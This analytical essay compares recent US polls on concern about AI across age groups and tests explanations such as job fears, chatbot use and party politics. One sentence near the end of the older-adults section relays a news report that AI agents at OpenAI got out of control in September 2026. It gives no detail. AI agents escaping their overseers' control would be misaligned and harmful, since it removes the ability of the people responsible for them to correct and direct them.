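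| Share in each age group, 2026 | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expect a negative impact on society (Pew, February) | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| Expect a negative impact on the US (Annenberg, February–March) | 53% | 47% | 36% | 32% |
| Expect a negative impact on the US (Annenberg, June–July) | 47% | 42% | 40% | 30% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June) | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

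Young adults in Pew's February survey were also the most likely to expect AI to affect them personally for the worse, at 37% compared with 28% to 30% in the older groups. But age made almost no difference to whether people thought AI was advancing too quickly, with 61% to 65% of each group agreeing that it was.

People aged 65 and over have the lowest figures in the first three rows and the highest in the last. One reason is probably the "not sure" option, which 21% of the oldest group chose in February, compared with 8% of young adults. Excluding those people, the share expecting a negative impact on society is 52% among young adults and 43% or 44% in each of the three older groups. The June question gave online respondents no such option, and some older people who are unsure what AI will do may have said they were more concerned than excited. Another reason may be that the questions are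 about different things. A 75-year-old can dislike dealing with AI at the bank or the doctor's without expecting it to damage the country.

Pew's February survey shows fairly clearly that young adults are the most pessimistic age group, 9 points ahead of the next. The evidence is weaker in Annenberg's data, because its summer survey included only 213 people under 30, which gives a margin of error of roughly 9 points for that group. The 17-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults is too large to be chance, but the gaps of 5 and 7 points between young adults and the two middle groups could be. The drop among young adults from 53% to 47% could easily be chance too.

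Annenberg has also compared the same people's answers over time, as Pew could do with its own panel, because 1,241 people answered both times. The overall share expecting a negative impact barely changed, from 42% to 39%, but individuals were less consistent. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the answers line up perfectly. Some people must have moved in each direction within four months, or else answered a little carelessly one of the times.

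### Two polls that seem to disagree

In March 2026, a telephone poll by Quinnipiac University found Gen Z no more worried about AI than their parents' generation. Interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers from March 19 to 23 and spoke to 1,397 adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. They asked separately how excited and how concerned people were about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks the answers down by generation.

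| | Gen Z (born 1997–2008) | Millennials (1981–1996) | Gen X (1965–1980) | Baby boomers (1946–1964) | Silent Generation (1928–1945) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very concerned | 35% | 39% | 36% | 39% | 31% |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 78% | 81% | 79% | 82% | 72% |
| Very or somewhat excited | 35% | 41% | 36% | 34% | 20% |

Gen Z in this poll covers nearly the same ages as Pew's 18-to-29 group. The four younger generations are about equally concerned. If about a fifth of the respondents were Gen Z, the margin of error for that group would be around 7 points, so the small differences among the four generations mean little.

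Most of the apparent contradiction with Pew's finding comes from how each pollster asked. Quinnipiac asks how concerned and how excited people are, while Pew asks only which feeling is stronger. Someone who is very concerned but just as excited therefore counts toward Quinnipiac's "very concerned" figure but not Pew's concerned share.

Subtracting the share of people who are excited from the share who are concerned allows a rough comparison of the two polls. In Quinnipiac's poll, the difference is 43 points for Gen Z, 40 for millennials, 43 for Gen X, 48 for baby boomers and 52 for the Silent Generation. In Pew's June survey, it is 44 points for young adults, 39 for each of the two middle groups and 55 for those aged 65 and over. Although the two differences don't measure quite the same thing, in both polls the oldest group leans furthest toward concern and the other groups are fairly close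 together.

Quinnipiac's result also describes a single month. If young adults had still been much less worried than older people, as they were in Pew's 2023 survey, Gen Z should have been clearly the least worried generation under 80. It was not, as we would expect if young adults' concern had caught up.

The other result that seems to conflict with the rise in concern comes from a poll of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, which Axios and the polling company Generation Lab ran between July 29 and August 4, 2026. Axios' *Youth poll* reports that 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier, though the concerned share had just risen by 8 points in a year.

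However, the 71% includes both people who have become more comfortable and people whose comfort hasn't changed, including anyone who is just as uneasy as before. Up to 29% may have become less comfortable. If 21% had become more comfortable, 50% had stayed the same and 29% had become less comfortable, the figure would still be 71%, even though comfort had fallen on balance.

People can become more comfortable with a chatbot on their phone while worrying more about what AI will do to the country. The question also relies on people remembering how they felt a year ago, which Pew avoids by asking about current feelings in each survey. And the age range includes people in their early thirties, who belong to a group whose concerned share rose only 3 points in Pew's latest survey.

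Cyrus Beschloss, the chief executive of Generation Lab, told Axios that the respondents were "kind of thumbs-down on everything", including the president, the economy and both political parties. Harvard's Institute of Politics found similar pessimism when it surveyed 2,024 Americans aged 18 to 29 from September 30 to October 7, 2026. Optimism about the country's future was at a record low, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). Peck and Talev (2026), in *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump*, put the share who think the country is going in the right direction at 9%, the lowest in a series that began in 2009.

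That series peaked in March 2021, eight months before Pew first asked about AI. Pew's starting point for young adults therefore came in a year when they were unusually hopeful about the country. Some of their later pessimism about AI may be part of a wider pessimism, but we can't tell how much from the Harvard figures.

### Other countries

Pew has also asked people in other countries whether they are more concerned or excited about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that across the 25 countries surveyed in 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited. The share was about half in the United States, which only Italy matched, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Across these countries, older adults were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited, as they had also been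 in the United States until then.

There are signs that the order is starting to shift elsewhere too. Pew and its local partners surveyed more than 42,000 people in 37 countries between early February and mid-May 2026. Horváth (2026) writes in *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya*, a report for the Hungarian news site 444, that the share of young people who are concerned is growing in many places. Lippert (2026) writes in Pew's own account of the survey, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, that concern is growing in some countries and is especially widespread in rich ones. Stan (2026) reports in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* that the European Commission has found a similar fear among younger workers in Europe.

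If young people in many rich countries are turning against AI at the same time, causes specific to the United States, such as its politics, can explain only part of the change. But growth in "many places" is a vague description that could include rises of only 2 or 3 points, which would be a much weaker parallel to the American rise of 16 points in two years.

International comparisons also depend heavily on the question asked. Across Pew's 25 countries, a median of 16% were more excited than concerned, and about twice that share were more concerned than excited. Yet in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across the 37 countries in a Gallup survey, although worry is high in the West. The two pollsters covered different sets of countries, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Roughly half of Brazilians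 told Pew in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited. A year later, in a poll that GZERO Media (2026) describes, Brazil ranked fourth in its belief that AI would be good for society, behind Nigeria, Vietnam and India. Opinion in Brazil may have changed in between, but people may also expect a technology to help society and still feel uneasy about having more of it in daily life.

### Has concern levelled off among older adults?

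For Americans over 30, the other surveys fit Pew's less neatly. In Gallup's yearly survey, the share of all adults who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. As young adults are about a fifth of the adult population, we can work out roughly what everyone else must have answered. If *x* is the share among people aged 30 and over in 2023, then

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × *x* = 40

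and *x* is about 43%. The same calculation gives about 30% for 2025 and 37% for 2026.

| Share of people aged 30 and over, estimated | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 43% | 30% | 37% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 55% | 51% | 52% |

In both surveys, young adults were 13 points less negative about AI than older adults in 2023 but more negative in 2026, by 10 points at Gallup and 3 at Pew. Older adults were less negative in 2026 than in 2023 in both surveys. Pew's figure for them hardly changed over that period, while Gallup's fell a long way and then rose by about half as much.

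Quinnipiac's polls also point to a recent rise among older people. The share of all adults who think AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gen Z cannot account for that rise alone, because if the share among everyone else had not changed, Gen Z's would have had to rise by about 55 points, from zero to its 2026 level of 55%. Part of the increase comes from people making up their minds, as the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. But among those with an opinion, the share expecting more harm still rose from about 54% to 62%.

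Quinnipiac offers no middle answer to this question, so a modest change in mood shows up more easily. Someone who leans slightly toward "more harm" has to choose it, whereas in Pew's survey they could say they were equally concerned and excited. Pew's question doesn't capture further increases in worry among people who are already more concerned than excited. Half of older Americans already gave that answer by 2023, so their worry could still be growing even if the share who give it stays level.

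Concern may also have changed since June. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll that YouGov ran with *The Economist* from September 18 to 21, following a public alarm that arose after Pew's surveys. Horváth recounts that earlier that month, news had broken of AI agents at OpenAI getting out of control, and researchers had begun to speak openly about dangers to humanity.

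Other surveys confirm Pew's finding that young adults have become more concerned about AI. Gallup found the same shift over the same two years, using a separate panel and a different question, and the surveys that seem to disagree are compatible with it. The plateau among older adults holds only in a limited sense. In both Gallup's and Pew's surveys, they are no more negative than they were in 2023, but their views have fluctuated since then and probably became more negative over the past year. Other surveys don't support the steady fall in concern that Pew found among people aged 50 to 64. Between 2025 and 2026, the concerned share of that group fell from 52% to 47% in Pew's surveys, while Gallup found negative views of AI rising in every age group.

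## Why did concern stop rising among people over 30?

Most of the rise in concern among older Americans happened between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and July and August 2023. Nationally, the concerned share rose from 38% to 52% in under eight months. Alec Tyson, an associate director of research at Pew, called this "a notable shift in public opinion" in TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It*. Any explanation of why concern later levelled off has to start with the causes of this rise.

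### The jump of 2023

The December survey came within three weeks of ChatGPT's release and showed almost no rise in concern. Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, described opinion as about the same as in November 2021. Concern rose over the following months, as people tried the chatbot or heard about it. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) links the rise to ChatGPT making AI an inescapable topic in the news.

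People heard more about AI in those months, but that alone would not have raised concern. In December 2022, the concerned share was 31% among adults who had heard a lot about AI, 39% among those who had heard a little and, by subtraction, about 46% among those who had heard nothing. If those shares had stayed the same while people moved into the better-informed groups, the national share would have fallen by about 1 point. It rose by 14 points because people who already knew something about AI became more concerned about it.

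Fear for their own jobs was probably not the main reason. TechNewsWorld reports that in a Pew survey published at the same time, 63% of adults who had heard of ChatGPT expected chatbots to have a minor effect or no effect on their job. Privacy looked like a bigger worry. Pew Research Center found that in the summer of 2023, 53% of adults said AI was doing more to hurt than to help people keep their personal information private, while 10% said the opposite.

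### Did the news shock pass?

Two people whom TechNewsWorld interviewed in August 2023 blamed the press for the jump. Rob Enderle, a technology analyst, said that articles about risks attract more readers than articles about benefits. Daniel Castro, who directed the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, said that Americans mostly saw negative headlines about AI and that the White House was also stressing the risks. Neither predicted that concern would level off, but if a burst of alarming news drove concern up, it should have stopped rising when the burst ended.

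AI stayed in the news, though. Kennedy and colleagues found that the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about it kept rising, but more slowly than during the jump, from 33% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. This measures current coverage imperfectly, because someone who read a lot about AI in 2023 and nothing since would still say they had heard a lot. It also doesn't show whether the news was good or bad.

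If concern stopped rising because a shock wore off, it should also have fallen. It fell only among people aged 50 to 64. It barely changed among people 65 and older and rose slightly among those aged 30 to 49.

Another of Castro's arguments fits the plateau better. Like Roetzer, he pointed out that people who answered in 2021 "were thinking about very different technologies". Someone who has adjusted to the new kind of AI has no reason to do so again a year later. We would then expect concern to rise sharply once and level off, which is roughly what Pew found among people over 30 as a whole.

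This doesn't explain why young adults' concern, which rose in 2023 as older adults' did, rose again after 2024. Young people may have had more new information to react to. Between 2022 and 2025, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 29 points among adults under 30, to 62%, and by 13 points among those aged 65 and over, to 32%. To test this explanation, researchers would need to ask people over several years what they picture when they hear "AI" and compare the answers with the news those people had seen.

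### Was concern already too high to rise further?

By the summer of 2023, about six in ten people over 50 were more concerned than excited about AI. Concern among older people may have stopped rising because few of the rest could be persuaded to worry. This explanation is an inference from the figures.

We can estimate how large this effect should be. The share of young adults outside the concerned group fell from 58% in 2023 to 45% in 2026, a net drop of 13 points, or about 22% of the original share. Suppose the same fraction of those outside the concerned group in each older age group had become concerned over the same period.

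| Age group | Concerned share, 2023 | Expected in 2026 | Actual, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30–49 | 48% | 60% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 68% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 70% | 59% |

A high starting level slows the rise only slightly. Concern in the oldest group should still have risen about 9 points, compared with 13 among young adults, but it fell 2. The starting level accounts for about 4 points of the 15-point difference between the two groups' changes.

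The calculation treats everyone outside the concerned group as equally easy to persuade, which may be wrong for people over 65. The 39% of them who were not in the concerned group in 2023 may have been mostly people with firm views or no interest in the subject. If so, the ceiling would be lower than the table suggests, and it could explain why concern among people over 65 stayed flat.

A ceiling cannot explain why concern stopped rising among people aged 30 to 49. Their concerned share stalled at about 48%, so more than half of the group could still have become concerned. The share among young adults rose past that level to 55%. A ceiling also cannot explain a fall, such as the one among people aged 50 to 64.

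### Do experienced workers feel better about AI?

The Star's *Young Americans become more hostile to AI, fearing job losses*, a Bloomberg story about Pew's 2026 survey, offers an economic explanation. It describes people who are well established at work as "increasingly positive" about AI and says this supports theories that the technology favours experience because it can take over much of the routine work that companies used to give to beginners. For example, a senior accountant who once checked a trainee's spreadsheets is still needed to check the software's.

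If this explained the trend, people in mid-career should have become more excited about AI, but the excited share barely changed between 2023 and 2026. It rose by 1 point among people aged 50 to 64 and fell by 1 point among those aged 30 to 49. The older group became less negative without becoming much more positive.

The answers to Pew's questions about the future give the same impression. In August 2024, Pew asked what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years, and Pew Research Center (2025) gives the answers by age. In February 2026, it asked the same question about "society" instead (Gottfried and colleagues). Because the wording changed, small differences are hard to interpret.

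| Age group | Positive, 2024 | Positive, 2026 | Negative, 2024 | Negative, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 21% | 14% | 31% | 48% |
| 30–49 | 16% | 17% | 35% | 39% |
| 50–64 | 16% | 18% | 40% | 38% |
| 65 and over | 14% | 15% | 31% | 35% |

People aged 50 to 64 were the only group whose views of AI's long-run effect became less negative, and that 2-point change could easily be chance. Meanwhile, the share of them who called themselves mainly concerned fell by 9 points. A new belief that AI would turn out well therefore does not explain the drop.

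Mid-career Americans have also grown more worried about work. Gallup found that the share of 45-to-59-year-olds who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country rose from 75% in 2025 to 84% in 2026. McClain and Park report that in Pew's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs rose between 2024 and 2026 by 8 points among people aged 30 to 49, to 74%, and by 3 points among those aged 50 to 64, to 72%.

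Someone can expect AI to destroy other people's jobs and still feel safe in her own, so questions about personal prospects are a better test of whether experience reassures people. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly survey of how Americans regard well-known companies, 33% of millennials thought AI would harm their job opportunities and wages, compared with 39% of Gen X and 37% of baby boomers (Washington Times, 2026). Gen X, who were about 46 to 61 years old, have longer careers behind them than millennials, so they should have been less worried if experience were reassuring.

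A weaker version of Bloomberg's argument could still be right. Some workers in their fifties may have feared in 2023 that AI would replace them, found three years later that it had not, and moved from "more concerned than excited" to "equally concerned and excited". That would match the shift in this group's answers. Whether experienced workers have done better in the payroll data is a separate question from how they feel. Pew could test whether a fading fear of job loss explains the shift by comparing employed and retired people of the same age, since retired people have no job to lose to AI.

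### Did using chatbots reassure people?

Castro also told TechNewsWorld that people usually worry less about a technology as they become familiar with it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Use grew in every age group that Gottfried and colleagues describe.

| Age group | Used chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Use them daily, 2026 | Change in concerned share, 2024–2026 |
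| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% | +16 points |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% | +4 points |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% | −9 points |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% | 0 points |

Pew changed this question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026 it asked whether people ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would count as a user under the earlier wording but might not under the later one, so the true growth may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

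The timing gives this explanation some support. The share of adults who said they interact with AI at least several times a day was 27% in December 2022 and 22% in February 2024, then rose to 31% by June 2025, according to Kennedy and colleagues' 2025 survey. Concern jumped while reported contact with AI was not increasing, and levelled off as contact increased.

People who use AI often are less worried about it. In June 2025, 42% of adults who interacted with AI at least several times a day were concerned, compared with 62% of those who did so less than several times a week. Part of that gap must come from people avoiding AI because they dislike it. Age also contributes, since 54% of people over 65 were in the less frequent group, compared with 26% of adults under 30.

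Even if using AI caused the whole 20-point gap, and starting to use a chatbot had the same effect, growing use could account for only about a third of the fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64. The share using chatbots rose by 17 points in that group, which should have lowered the concerned share by 0.17 × 20, or about 3 points, but Pew found a fall of 9. Among people aged 30 to 49, use grew by 20 points, which on the same assumption should have lowered concern by 4 points. Concern instead rose by 4, so something else must have more than cancelled out the effect of growing use.

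The theory also fits poorly with another comparison between age groups. Use grew by 11 points among both the youngest and the oldest adults, but concern rose by 16 points among the youngest and not at all among the oldest. Young adults were the most likely to use chatbots in both years, and their opinion of AI worsened the most.

In Gallup's early 2026 survey of 14-to-29-year-olds, daily AI users felt much better about AI than people who never used it, but were less enthusiastic than daily users had been a year earlier. AI made 44% of daily users excited, compared with 4% of non-users, and made 18% of daily users angry, compared with 59% of non-users. But excitement among daily users had fallen 18 points in a year, from about 62%, and hopefulness had fallen 11 points. Changes in their anger and anxiety were not statistically significant. Comparing users with non-users in a single year would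 suggest that using AI makes people like it more, and would miss the decline in enthusiasm among users.

Older users may have had better experiences. In February 2026, Pew asked chatbot users whether the tools helped or hurt their creativity. Among users aged 50 to 64, about 48% said they helped and 17% said they hurt, compared with about 38% and 30% of young adult users. If good experiences reassure people, they could have calmed older users but not younger ones. However, Gottfried and colleagues found that answers about other effects, such as those on productivity and personal relationships, differed little by age.

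Pew's August 2024 survey asked about both chatbot use and concern, so Pew could compare concern among users and non-users within each age group. This would remove the distortion from age. To show whether the chatbot use or the lower concern came first, Pew would need repeated answers from the same people.

### Did politics pull the age groups apart?

Republicans used to be clearly more worried about AI than Democrats, but by 2025 they no longer were. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives the Democratic figures for three of Pew's surveys and the Republican figure for 2025. Each party's figures include independents who lean toward it. The Republican figure for 2023 comes from Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* (2025). The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate based on Tech Brew's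 statement that the gap was then about 15 points.

| Concerned share | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | about 45% | 59% | 50% |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% |

Concern jumped by about the same amount in both parties in 2023. It then fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 5 among Democrats. This looks much like the split between age groups, and since Democrats have a large lead among younger voters, the party and age splits could reflect the same trend.

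The Washington Times suggests a partisan reason for the split. In the 2024 Axios Harris poll, Republicans and Democrats had similar opinions of AI companies. By 2026, Republicans thought far better of them, after a Republican administration had made AI development a priority and removed some federal oversight. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The timing fits the 50-to-64 group fairly well, because most of its fall in concern came after August 2024.

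Arithmetic rules out party as the main cause, at least in its simple form. Let *r* be the share of an age group that leans Republican, and ignore the few people who lean toward neither party. If Republicans of every age moved by −9 points between 2023 and 2025 and Democrats of every age by +5, the group's concerned share should have changed by

−9*r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − 14*r*

Over those two years, concern actually fell 7 points among people aged 50 to 64, which would require 86% of them to be Republicans. It rose 5 points among young adults, which would require none of them to be Republicans.

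With more realistic numbers, party leaves most of the difference unexplained. If 60% of the older group and 35% of the younger one leaned Republican, the formula would give a change of about −3 points for the older group and 0 for the younger. Party would account for 3 to 4 points of the 12-point difference between the two groups.

Party could matter more if its effect differed by age, for example if older Republicans warmed to AI while young Republicans did not. Pew's answers broken down by both party and age would show whether that happened. People also change parties, and some of those who had become Republicans by 2025 may already have been less worried about AI, which would shift the party figures without anyone's opinion of AI changing.

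Republicans may also have stopped warming to AI. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Republicans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any political group. Over the same year, the share of people aged 50 to 64 who were concerned about AI in Pew's surveys fell by another 5 points.

### Could several causes together explain the plateau?

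Since 2023, people aging into the 50-to-64 group from the less worried group below it have lowered its concerned share by about 2 points. Chatbot use could have lowered it by another 3 points, and party by 3 more. These effects add up to 8 of the 12 points, and the remaining 4 are within sampling error. The total is an upper estimate because it attributes the whole gap in concern between frequent and infrequent users to chatbot use, and because it counts some people twice, such as Republicans who took up ChatGPT.

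The same assumptions wrongly predict a fall in concern among people aged 30 to 49. Growing use should have lowered their concerned share by about 4 points, and party by about 1 more if slightly under half of them lean Republican, but Pew found a rise of 3. So if chatbots and politics did reassure people in their fifties, something else raised concern among people in their thirties and forties. It may have been a milder form of whatever raised concern among young adults. If so, concern in the middle of the age range stayed roughly level because two opposing forces offset each other, not because opinion had settled.

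## Do fears about jobs explain the rise among young adults?

Most commentators attribute the rise among young adults to fear that AI will take jobs. SmarterX calls job insecurity "the reason" young Americans are souring on AI, and TechSpot (2026) describes job loss as a leading worry among people who are concerned. Pew's data do not support either claim, because Pew did not ask for reasons in 2026. McClain and Park report both the rise in concern and the growing expectation of job losses, but do not claim that one caused the other.

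### The reasons people gave in 2021

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* gives the reasons that people who were more concerned than excited named most often in 2021:

- people losing jobs: 19%
- privacy problems, surveillance or hacking: 16%
- the loss of human connection and human qualities: 12%
- AI becoming too powerful: 8%
- people misusing AI: 8%
- people relying on AI too much: 7%
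- failures and flaws in the technology: 6%

Job loss was the most common reason for concern in 2021, but fewer than one in five concerned people named it, or about 7% of all adults. These figures cover all ages. If young adults had the same reasons as everyone else, about 6% of them were concerned mainly because of jobs in 2021. That share would need to have risen to about 30%, or more than half of the young adults who are now concerned, for job fears to explain the whole 24-point rise since then. That is possible, but Pew would have to repeat the 2021 question to find out.

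### Expected job losses and concern in each age group

In August 2024 and June 2026, Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The table shows the answers alongside the change in the share of people concerned about AI between the two surveys.

| Age group | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | Change | Change in concerned share |
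| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 points | +4 points |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 points | −9 points |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 points | 0 points |

The four age groups rank in the same order by change in job pessimism as by change in concern about AI. Young adults had the largest rise in both, while people aged 50 to 64 had the smallest rise in job pessimism and the only fall in concern. If the two changes were unrelated, the rankings would match about one time in 24.

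That is suggestive, but it rests on only four groups, and another pair of samples could easily have put them in a different order. The rises of 12 and 8 points differ by less than the margin of error for such a comparison, as do the rises of 5 and 3 points.

The changes in job pessimism also look too small to explain the changes in concern. Suppose that in every age group the concerned share is 40 points higher among people who expect fewer jobs than among everyone else, which is twice the gap Pew found between people who rarely use AI and people who use it several times a day. A 12-point rise in job pessimism would then add 0.12 × 40, or about 5 points, to the concerned share of young adults, but Pew found a rise of 16 points. On the same assumption, the share would rise by about 3 points among people aged 30 to 49, 1 point among those aged 50 to 64 and 2 points in the oldest group. These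 estimates are close for two of the groups, but 11 points too low for young adults and 10 points too high for people aged 50 to 64, the two groups whose answers changed most.

This calculation only counts people who changed their minds about jobs. Most young adults already expected job losses in 2024, and some may have started to take the prospect more seriously, for example because they had begun looking for work. Pew's question doesn't measure that. Job fears could therefore explain more than 5 points if the same expectation came to worry young adults more than older people.

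Fears about jobs can explain young adults' higher concern only if expecting job losses worries them more than it worries people aged 30 to 64. In 2026, the three age groups under 65 were within 2 points of one another in expecting job losses, yet the share concerned about AI was 55% among adults under 30, 51% among those aged 30 to 49 and 47% among those aged 50 to 64. In 2024, young adults had been 8 points less pessimistic about jobs than people aged 50 to 64. Closing that gap might explain why their concern caught up with the older group's, but not why it ended up 8 points higher. People aged 65 and over fit the explanation worst, since they are the least likely to expect job losses and the most likely to be concerned. Most of them have retired, so their concern probably has other sources.

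Group figures also cannot show whether the same people changed their answers to both questions. The young adults who newly expect job losses might mostly have been concerned about AI already, while others became concerned for reasons unrelated to work. Pew asked both questions in the same two surveys, so it could compare each person's answers.

### Does it matter how far ahead pollsters ask?

Paul Roetzer of SmarterX accepts Pew's result on jobs but thinks the 20-year horizon makes it much less useful. He calls 20 years "an absurd timeline to even ask someone about" and would give far more weight to a question about the next two years, though he guesses the result would be very similar.

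Other polls suggest his guess is about right for the public as a whole. Gallup asks about the next 10 years, and the Quinnipiac University Poll doesn't specify a period.

| Poll in 2026 | Period | All adults expecting fewer jobs | Youngest group expecting fewer jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew | 20 years | 71% | 73% (ages 18–29) |
| Gallup | 10 years | 79% | 75% (ages 18–29) |
| Quinnipiac | None stated | 70% | 81% (born 1997–2008) |

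In SmarterX's survey of more than 2,100 professionals, 71% said AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates over the next three years. The respondents were not a random sample of the public, and each pollster worded the question differently. Still, the national figure seems to depend little on the time frame.

The time period each question covers may matter more for comparing age groups. Young adults stand out only in Quinnipiac's poll, where the older generations were at 71%, 67%, 66% and 57%. Quinnipiac's question states no period, so people may think about the current job market, which matters most to those trying to enter it. Pew's question covers 20 years, which affects young people far more than their parents, because a 25-year-old will then be 45 and a 55-year-old will probably have retired.

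Pew asked about the same time horizon in both surveys, so the horizon cannot have caused the rise from 61% to 73%. But it may have hidden part of the change, because someone who in 2024 expected AI to take jobs by 2040, and who now expects it next year, would give the same answer both times. If young adults have moved their expected date forward more than older people, Pew's figures understate the difference between the age groups.

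### When did young adults become more pessimistic about jobs?

Pew has no figures on expected job losses between 2024 and 2026, but Gallup's yearly survey shows how expectations changed during part of that period. The share of young adults expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026. The share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%, which brought young adults close to other age groups. Over the same year, the share of young adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points.

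Older people changed less on both questions. I used population shares as before to estimate that the share of people aged 30 and over who expected fewer jobs rose by about 4 points, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by about 7. So in Gallup's data, too, the age group whose worry about jobs grew more also turned more strongly against AI.

However, Gallup's age groups do not follow the same order as those in Pew's table. Gallup's 45-to-59 group also became much more pessimistic about jobs, while Pew's 50-to-64 group had the smallest rise in concern. The age ranges and periods differ, but if expected job losses drove concern, Pew should not have found concern falling among people in their fifties in the same year that Gallup found them growing more pessimistic about jobs.

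The timing of job fears fits only part of the rise in concern among young adults. Among all adults, the share expecting job losses in Gallup's survey slipped from 75% to 73% in 2025, then rose to 79% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls it rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Job fears therefore seem to have grown mainly after the spring of 2025, which matches the rise in young adults' concern from 47% to 55%. They fit the earlier rise from 39% to 47% less well, because it was complete by June 2025, unless young people's job fears had started growing while everyone else's were shrinking. Pew's job question can't show whether job fears contributed to the 2023 jump, because its comparison by age starts in 2024.

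### Fear for the country's jobs and fear for one's own

People can expect fewer jobs in the United States without expecting to be out of work themselves. One woman in her 70s who told Pew in 2021 that AI would eliminate jobs was worried about other people, asking, "Then what will those people do to survive in life?"

In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Gen Z expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 26% of those with a job were very or somewhat concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, and 53% were not concerned at all. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 34% among employed millennials, 25% among Gen X and 35% among baby boomers. Only 800 respondents had jobs, so the margin of error for the Gen Z workers is probably around 10 points, and any of these differences could be due to chance. Still, the poll gives no sign that young workers fear for their current jobs more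 than older workers do. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans in general find it easier to predict a bad labour market than to imagine being hurt by it themselves. SmarterX found the same gap among professionals, only 20% of whom were concerned about their own role.

A question about their present job may not capture young people's worries about work, though. A student who works in a coffee shop can be sure that AI won't replace her there and still worry about the accounting career she is studying for. Only 21% of employed Gen Z respondents used AI in their work, compared with 37% of millennials and 39% of Gen X, so many Gen Z workers may have jobs that AI has barely affected. Quinnipiac also asked only people with jobs, which leaves out anyone still looking for a first one.

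Harvard's Institute of Politics surveyed 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 from November 3 to 7, 2025. Its *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) reports that 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% who said the same of outsourcing to other countries and 31% of immigration. When asked how advances in AI would affect their own opportunities, 44% expected to lose some and 14% expected to gain.

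These answers reflect personal fear much more directly than Pew's question does, but the 59% combines two levels of worry. In Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025), 26% called AI a major threat and 33% a minor one, while 23% saw no threat and 16% didn't know. Even if everyone who saw a major threat was also more concerned than excited about AI, they would account for only about half of the young adults who gave Pew that answer in 2025 or 2026. Some of the other half may have seen a minor threat, but a minor threat to one's prospects seems a weak reason to be concerned about AI as a whole.

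In Harvard's survey, 49% of college graduates expected fewer opportunities, compared with 45% of current students and 42% of people with no degree who were not in college. We would expect a wider gap if the fear were mainly about graduates' first office jobs, which AI is popularly thought to threaten most.

Harvard left the question about AI and job prospects out of its spring 2026 survey, so we don't know whether the 59% has grown. It did ask 342 students at four-year colleges how hard it would be for their classmates to find a permanent job, and 70% expected it to be difficult (Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026)). That question was about the state of the economy and did not mention AI.

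### Entry-level prospects and anger

Zach Hrynowski, a senior education researcher at Gallup, says in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that Gen Z may be growing angrier about AI because it is worsening job prospects for entry-level workers. He points out that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest, and contrasts them with mid-career people who experiment with AI without feeling threatened by it.

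The age pattern supports the jobs explanation to some extent. A 27-year-old has probably applied for jobs and a 15-year-old probably hasn't, so anger about hiring should be greatest at the top of the age range. But people in their late twenties differ from teenagers in many other ways, such as paying rent and following the news, and any of these differences could produce the same pattern.

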